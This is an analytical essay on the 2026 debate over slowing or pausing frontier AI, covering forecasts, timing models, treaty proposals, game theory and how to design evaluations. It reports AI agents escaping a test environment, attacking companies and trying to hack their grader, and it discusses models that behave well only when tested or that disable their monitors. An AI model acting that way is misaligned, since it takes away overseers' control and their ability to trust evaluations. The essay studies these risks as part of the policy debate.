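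In July 2026 a group of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 华尔街见闻's *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts their number at more than 1,200. The agents coordinated with one another, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system grading their work.

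Amodei accepts that the incident hurt no one and did very little economic damage, but he worries about a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei treats an imagined disaster as nearly real. The agents in the July incident would have had to be far more capable to cause one, so it was not a typical near miss, but he expects developers to make them that capable within a year. Someone who doubts his forecast can reasonably take the incident as a sign that even a serious loss of control does little harm.

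The forecast period ends in September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, critics will probably call it a false alarm, though companies may have prevented the takeover by fixing their systems. The incident is better evidence than a year without a takeover would be because, like the Y2K tests on unrepaired computers, it shows what a system did before anyone corrected the fault. Amodei says that Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe. Google's Gemini attacked three companies in the spring, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026).

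### Who agreed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the other leaders responded on the day the essay appeared. Musk, whose company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz presents Musk's support as a shock because he had stayed out of earlier calls by the industry, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

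Altman also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, had already gone much further, calling for a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls the agreement rare but notes that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

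### "This is becoming a panic"

President Trump told the overreaction story the next day. He said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", similarly said, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

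The best evidence for this view is that laboratories ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed. A pause can't explain the absence of catastrophe, so that absence should count for more than it would have if they had paused. But it is evidence about the models of those years, which Amodei agrees were not very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about systems that can work in large groups and break into other companies' computers.

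Trump himself treated the danger as real. A week after the essay, he said his government would do nothing to stifle AI, but he also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, 凤凰网科技 reports.

### Lost cures

Amodei begins his essay with the strongest objection to slowing AI. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right and a slowdown delayed those cures, more people would die of those diseases.

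*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how long it could be worth delaying superintelligence, which roughly means AI that far surpasses people in nearly everything. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who has warned about the dangers of AI since long before chatbots. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so a delay could mean deaths that it would have prevented.

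In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. This result depends on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 more years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

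The choice isn't only between now and never, because safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom assumes that it removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and finds the wait that gives people the most years of life on average:

wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if developers launched today, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is r, which is about 0.105 if a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these waits:

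| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years 4 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 2 years 7 months | 3 years 11 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 8 months |

In the model, waiting another year makes sense as long as the extra safety research saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. If safety research is very slow, waiting gains so little that it is best to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk that everyone dies. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%, a level few people would be comfortable with, and then launch.

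Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. In this version, people should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with the life they already have. They should launch sooner if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

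Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He thinks researchers would learn fastest once they could test the finished system, so he favors moving quickly until developers can build it, then pausing before wide release, often for some months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing now rather than in 2023, though Bostrom's ideal pause would come later still.

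In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves out people who have not been born, and he warns that readers would need to consider other factors before deciding which timing is best overall. The omission matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Bostrom showed in earlier work that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely and future people counted equally.

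Averages can also hide how risky the gamble is. At a 97% risk, people have a 3% chance of about 1,400 more years, which averages out to 42 years. In the model, this is slightly better than a certain 40 years, but hardly anyone would take the gamble.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would loosely quote its surgery comparison as a case for speed. The reply was that the paper examines one ethical view, which its author does not endorse all things considered. That did not reassure Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

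About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and critics of a one-year AI pause may one day blame it for all of those deaths. They would have to assume that superintelligence would have prevented every death from the day it arrived. Bostrom doubts that even nearly superintelligent systems would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines usually need long clinical trials and then time to reach people. Some of the high estimates of deaths blamed on restricting DDT and delaying Golden Rice rest on similar assumptions about how soon and how well the technology would have worked.

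### China would gain

Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown is competition with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Sacks makes the same argument, that rivals who don't share the worries behind a slowdown would catch up. Berkowitz found no sign that anyone in China was similarly changing their mind about AI.

Amodei agrees with much of this. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. If American companies are eight months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace, the Chinese companies will catch up after 16 months. The Americans will have made eight months of progress in that time, so slowing down will have gained them eight months.

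In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If Sacks's figure is right, American companies cannot gain that much time alone without losing the lead, so Amodei's plan depends on its hardest step, an agreement with China. Sacks's estimate is the best evidence for the story that rivals gain from a pause, but it is evidence against a long slowdown by one country, since a slowdown of a few months would fit within the lead.

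China may have its own reasons to cooperate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposes forcing companies to slow down but thinks the United States and China can have useful talks about shared risks. Garekar reports that China is developing its own AI rules but that global cooperation looks unlikely before a major incident.

### Companies protecting themselves

Other critics think Amodei's plan would mainly help Anthropic. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Trump seems to suspect the opposite, since he asked why the companies wanted rules that could bankrupt them.

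*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives the fullest version of the charge. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public. He argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, including the use of outside evaluators, whom a company could end up paying or hiring.

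The danger could be real even if Anthropic benefits, and Karpf does not deny the danger. He wants the government to regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm, whereas Sacks cites a similar suspicion as a reason to leave them alone. Karpf's charge also doesn't easily explain why three competitors supported a plan that supposedly favours Anthropic, though slower development might save all four companies money.

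Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made a related charge when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent subscribers across the United States. They say the companies broke antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and that paid subscriptions will be worth less as a result (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

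The plaintiffs object to rival companies deciding together to slow down. They do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They also do not think AI is safe. Their lead lawyer said AI could "kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements.

As evidence, the plaintiffs point to the leaders' public statements on 12 September and a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies. The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The companies could reply that praising an essay is not agreeing to its terms, particularly when nobody had settled how much to slow down. To show what subscribers lost, the plaintiffs would also need to show which better models subscribers would otherwise have had, and when.

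The companies face a legal risk even if the plaintiffs lose. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said they could start without one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

### "They warned us and carried on"

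The opposite accusation is that AI companies say their work could be catastrophic and do it anyway. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned and said the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". 华尔街见闻 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes mass extinction this decade above 10%. Kratsios told Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop, and does not need anyone to force it to.

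The companies usually answer that a firm that stops alone changes little, because its competitors continue. Employees have said the same. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. If competition is the problem, Kratsios's advice does not solve it, and the lawsuit may discourage the companies from solving it together.

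But this answer is a weaker excuse than the companies may want. A firm that is ahead can pause for part of its lead without falling behind. Bostrom considers this the kind of pause least likely to backfire, although he thinks the leading firm is only a few months ahead. A firm can also pause just long enough to fix a particular fault. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model.

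These are short delays by single companies. The four companies have not announced a common limit on how fast they develop AI, and Amodei never proposed that they stop. If an AI system does serious harm, people can quote the companies' own leaders, rather than rely on hindsight, to claim that the companies could have foreseen it. If the leaders had said nothing, they would have been easier to defend, but the public would have known less about the danger.

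### What the polls say

In a Pew Research Center survey published in August 2026, more than half of Americans surveyed said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to 凤凰网科技. Job losses were one of their main worries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Being concerned about AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting a pause.

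In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Americans chose the rules by 80% to 9%, with support from 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The question at least included a downside to the rules, but slower development is an abstract one.

Soon after the 2023 letter, YouGov asked more than 20,000 Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Between 58% and 61% said yes, depending on the wording, and about a fifth said no. When the research group Rethink Priorities let people choose a neutral answer, support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, so many supporters probably did not feel strongly.

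None of these surveys shows how opinion would hold once people felt the drawbacks of a pause. Most Germans supported their country's exit from nuclear power for years, but after an energy crisis most said it was wrong. Agreement between the parties may not last either. Huamani reports that several Democratic leaders want sweeping regulation of AI, while Republicans have largely followed Trump. The experiments on partisan blame suggest that if one party imposed a pause, the other party's supporters would be quick to find fault with it.

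How people judged a slowdown would depend largely on which costs they noticed. Voters would notice if it lowered share prices and their pensions lost value, but few would miss a medicine that nobody had invented yet.

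## How should an AI pause be set up so that it can last and be judged fairly?

People who set up an AI pause can decide what information will exist when the argument over blame begins, though they can't choose which drawbacks voters will notice. Most of the choices involved have precedents in past pauses. We can only infer whether they would help an AI pause, because nobody has tried them together on any technology.

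### Predictions that someone can check

Supporters of a pause could start by writing down what they fear and how likely they think it is to happen by a given date. Opponents could do the same for the benefits they expect people to lose. In the Y2K dispute, Quiggin could check the Gartner Group's forecast that 35% of failures would come in 1999 because it included a number and a date.

A pause can make such a forecast hard to judge, though. If people predict a disaster by next September and then pause to prevent it, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence of whether they were right. They can avoid this problem by predicting the result of a test instead. For example, they might predict that an existing AI model, left alone with a hard task in a secure laboratory, will try to switch off the software that monitors it.

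An example with invented numbers shows how much more a test can reveal. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and a planned test finds the specified failure 80% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 500, and the test finds the failure in 400 of those. It also finds the failure in 50 of the other 500. The danger is therefore real in 400 of the 450 cases where the test finds the failure (89%), and in 100 of the 550 cases where it doesn't (18%).

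| Starting belief that the danger is real | After a pause and a quiet outcome | After the test finds the failure | After the test does not find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 89% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 67% |

A sceptic at 10% and a believer at 90% are still 80 percentage points apart after a quiet pause. If the test finds the failure, the gap shrinks to 52 points. If a second, independent test also finds it, the gap shrinks to about 12 points.

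These results depend on how well the tests detect danger. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If models learned to recognise a test and behave well in it, the test might find a real danger only 30% of the time. A clean result would then lower the observer's belief that the danger is real from 50% to just 44%.

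Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A commenter quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* compares some tests to locking a drinker in a liquor store and then calling him a violent drunk. If half of all harmless systems failed in such artificial conditions, a failure would raise the observer's belief that the system is dangerous to only 62%.

Evaluators could measure beforehand how often their tests miss faults and how often they raise false alarms. They could estimate the miss rate by planting known faults in some models, and the false alarm rate by running the same test on older models that nobody considers dangerous. People would still disagree about how more capable models would behave, because tests on today's models can't settle that.

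### What to compare the pause with

In the experiments on Policy A, people who had to defend one side chose the regions that helped their case. Supporters and critics of an AI pause could limit this by agreeing on the comparison cases before anyone knows the results.

A country that stays outside the pause is a poor comparison if it has been copying the leader. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would slow down too. Its record would then understate how fast AI would have advanced without the pause, and with that both the benefits people lost and the dangers they avoided.

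Comparing projects within the pause might work better. If many developers wanted exemptions for similar low-risk projects, the authority could approve a randomly chosen half at once and the rest six months later, then compare the benefits and accidents in the two groups. Developers who had to wait would have reason to complain, and nobody could responsibly run such a lottery with systems that might cause a catastrophe. The lottery would therefore show the benefits lost to the pause, but evidence about the danger would still have to come from tests.

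All this needs funding from the start. Nobody funded such work for the Y2K repair, which is partly why people still argue about the repair. In the 1970s, NIH supported tests that helped persuade it to relax the recombinant DNA rules. American embryo research, by contrast, stalled once its ethics board ran out of money.

Evaluators whose jobs depend on a pause may be slow to conclude that it should end. The government could reduce this problem by paying them a fixed sum until several years after the pause is due to end, whatever they find. Critics and supporters of the pause could each name half the team. This would make it harder for either side to dismiss the results as the other's work, though it would not remove bias.

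### Who decides?

AI companies are badly placed to impose a pause on one another, because their critics already suspect them of protecting themselves and some of their customers are suing them. A government or an international body would have more legitimacy. The most detailed plan for an international pause is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

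Under the MIRI treaty, countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips in a monitored building if it was more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

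Scher and colleagues believe this would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025. They assume that advanced AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips, and that the United States and China could persuade or force nearly everyone else to comply. They accept that neither government was worried enough to sign.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the treaty, and both would have to agree to any lasting change. A small group can start a pause, as three governments did with nuclear testing. But a pause's legitimacy also depends on those who lose by it, and most countries could do little more than make recommendations. As a last resort, members could attack AI facilities in countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond quickly and could admit more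 members later.

Critics also fear that governments would misuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Supporters of a treaty reply that without one, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it, but anyone who doubts either has less reason to accept the surveillance.

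### What stays allowed, and what the pause costs

The Stockholm Convention lets countries keep using DDT against disease-carrying insects, which makes it harder to blame the treaty for malaria deaths. The MIRI treaty has similar exemptions. People could keep using existing AI systems, and researchers could develop specialised ones for purposes such as diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

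Exemptions are harder to define for AI than for an insecticide, because a drug company may want the same general-purpose model that would speed up AI research. The treaty partly deals with this by limiting training regardless of what the model is for. Some useful medical models would probably need more training than the limits allow, and people would have to do without them.

The authority that runs a pause could publish an annual estimate of such losses, with a range. None of the pauses discussed so far had one. This proposal is an inference from Golden Rice and DDT, where critics produced their own figures and other people repeated them without the assumptions. Opponents of a pause will publish estimates even if the authority doesn't, so supporters have less reason to fear that official figures would help the other side. An official estimate would also show which exemptions are most worth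 granting. Scher and colleagues set a modest example by listing their own plan's drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and costs to industry and financial markets.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments cannot judge a pause fairly, or trust one another to keep it, if they don't know what developers are doing. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the use of outside evaluators in Amodei's plan. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that this was the only one of the plan's three steps that was a firm commitment.

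*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine four claims stated in advance, including that no model has tried this while OpenAI's staff were using it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

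Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo independently establishes it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The agreements are good evidence that a company can give outsiders access and allow them to publish criticism. They are weaker evidence that outsiders could verify a pause, because OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed what each could see.

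A public authority could choose and pay the evaluators instead. Under the MIRI treaty, American and Chinese auditors would work inside selected high-risk organisations. Companies and governments would reasonably worry about spying, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets. To reduce that risk, auditors could report only whether a company had broken the rules, but a rival government may not believe their verdict without seeing the evidence.

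### Would rivals want to pause?

Inspectors are of little use if both governments would rather race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when a pause would serve each country's own interests. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but anyone can check their mathematics.

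In their model, two countries each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if it wins that way, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both countries suffer a catastrophe. A country whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

C is how bad losing control would be, measured against a safe win worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. L is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all. A similar formula gives the point at which a country would pause even if its rival raced. For two evenly matched countries, the formulas give these results:

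| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

If a government thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, it should pause in all three rows, whatever its rival does. In the middle range, each country will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, so inspections help most there.

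A large lead can make matters worse. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win nine times out of ten if both paused or both raced. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the follower races, because the follower sees a chance to overtake.

The model shows that a pause need not go against a country's interests, but it doesn't show that any government sees a pause that way. It treats each country as a single decision-maker and leaves out elections. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried about losing control of AI, citing expert statements, polls and summits from 2023 to 2025. But President Trump has dismissed warnings about this, which is evidence against their claim.

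### How long could a pause hold?

Even two governments that both want a pause may not be able to keep it going, because cheating gets easier over time. In the main example in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that secretly carried on after the leader had stopped would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months, so a follower that began cheating after a year would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7.

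Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. He assumes that a pause is worth 2.5 to each country if both keep it, while successful cheating is worth 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. With a 32% chance of being caught, a country that cheats can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

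The less time there is to catch a cheat, the better the monitoring has to be. In the example, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme are enough to deter cheating at the start. Two years later, they would have to uncover it in 15 months. Neither country gains enough from the pause to justify monitoring that takes less than 18 months, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9 of the pause.

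| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot begin |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot begin |

Gan chose these values for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. If he uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from another part of his model, the pause works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so the follower could cheat without fear. The direction of change is more reliable than the exact months, and governments could use it to extend a pause by making inspections cheaper or slowing the growth in computing power.

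### How should it end?

The recombinant DNA pause came with a planned meeting to discuss its end, but the MIRI treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and have agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades.

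Such an exit condition leaves a lot to judgement, and people who don't want the pause to end can always say that researchers disagree. Governments could break it into testable parts, for example by requiring that evaluators find 95 of 100 faults planted in a model, or that inspectors account for 99% of the largest chips. Companies would then train their models to pass the tests. Evaluators could keep the details secret and change them, but someone would still have to judge whether the new test was fair.

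A fixed end date reassures opponents that the pause is not a disguised ban, but it also lets companies wait it out. At the growth rate Gan uses, they would come out of a two-year pause with 16 times as much computing power and could resume development at a much faster pace than when they stopped. A fixed date does make cheating near the end pointless. In Gan's example of a three-year pause, a follower that began cheating in the last four months would not catch up before the leader restarted.

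An open-ended pause removes the reward for waiting, but critics can say it will be permanent. That is plausible, since California's ban on new reactors is fifty years old. People who might accept one year without new AI models may oppose a pause they expect never to end. Fixed dates are not fully believable either, because six of the seven earlier pauses with an end or review date ran past it.

Much therefore depends on whether the pause continues or ends when nobody reaches a decision. If it continues, its supporters gain by blocking agreement, as opponents of whaling have since 1990. If it ends, its critics gain by blocking agreement. The MIRI treaty uses both rules. Its technical staff could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The main limits would stay until both governments agreed to change them.

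A compromise would be a one-year pause that governments could renew after seeing the evaluators' evidence. If they failed to decide, the limits on lower-risk training would lapse, while those on the riskiest training would last another six months. A country that wanted to race could still gain by blocking a decision, but less than if all the limits lapsed at once. This proposal is an inference from the earlier cases, and no one has tried it. The agreement in Gan's example fails in its second year, so annual reviews would also suit it better than the MIRI treaty's reviews every three years.

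### Acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting for good evidence may be dangerous. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He uses no mathematical model and assumes that governments would act mainly by limiting large training runs. He considers five of these developments almost impossible to reverse, including cheaper training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips; and four easier to reverse, such as governments' refusal to allow inspections.

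Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train an advanced model but only a few to run it. If they created a dangerous model, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips, and no one knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy of it. Barnett adds that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so he wants governments to act early.

That argument could justify almost any pause, because it doesn't require evidence that a particular model is dangerous. But the steps Barnett recommends would not halt anything. They include tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few countries and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He also suggests permanent inspectors like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Governments could take these steps now and use test results to decide whether to pause.

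Bostrom prefers a late pause, which Barnett would consider too late. They disagree mainly about whether a developer could keep a superintelligent system contained while people studied it.

### Could a pause make things worse?

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes how its writer, who supported a pause, became warier of one after an online conversation with antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. According to antra, a country has to reveal its nuclear weapons to deter anyone but can benefit from AI in secret, so a ban would reward cheating more than arms control does. The contributor also argues that the threat of regulation would push chips onto the black market, that politicians would find it almost impossible to end a pause, and that AI systems might learn to treat people as opponents.

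The writer replied that these incentives depend on how governments design the pause, and that governments should prepare the rules before a crisis. Antra expects politicians to discard any prepared plan once people are frightened, and says that any one of these weaknesses would make a pause unworkable.

That goes too far. The nuclear test pause had several weaknesses and still lasted nearly three years. Antra also thinks countries could restrict AI training for at most three or four years before someone cheated, which would leave time for a short pause. Antra sees value in futures where AI flourishes and people lose power, which most supporters of a pause want to prevent. But the point about secret benefits doesn't depend on those values, and it is a good reason to verify a pause rather than rely on promises.

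Badly designed limits could also backfire by letting a rival catch up. In one of Gan's simulations, the leading country slows down whenever its monthly risk gets too high. If the follower is ignored, this cuts the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the slowdown comes late, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up, so the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80% to 97%.

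A joint pause works much better in the same model, even allowing for the faster restart. If both countries stop for two years and continue their safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 7%. These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country has safely built AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. If the other country carries on until it has built such a system too, the pause only reduces the chance from 99% to 79%.
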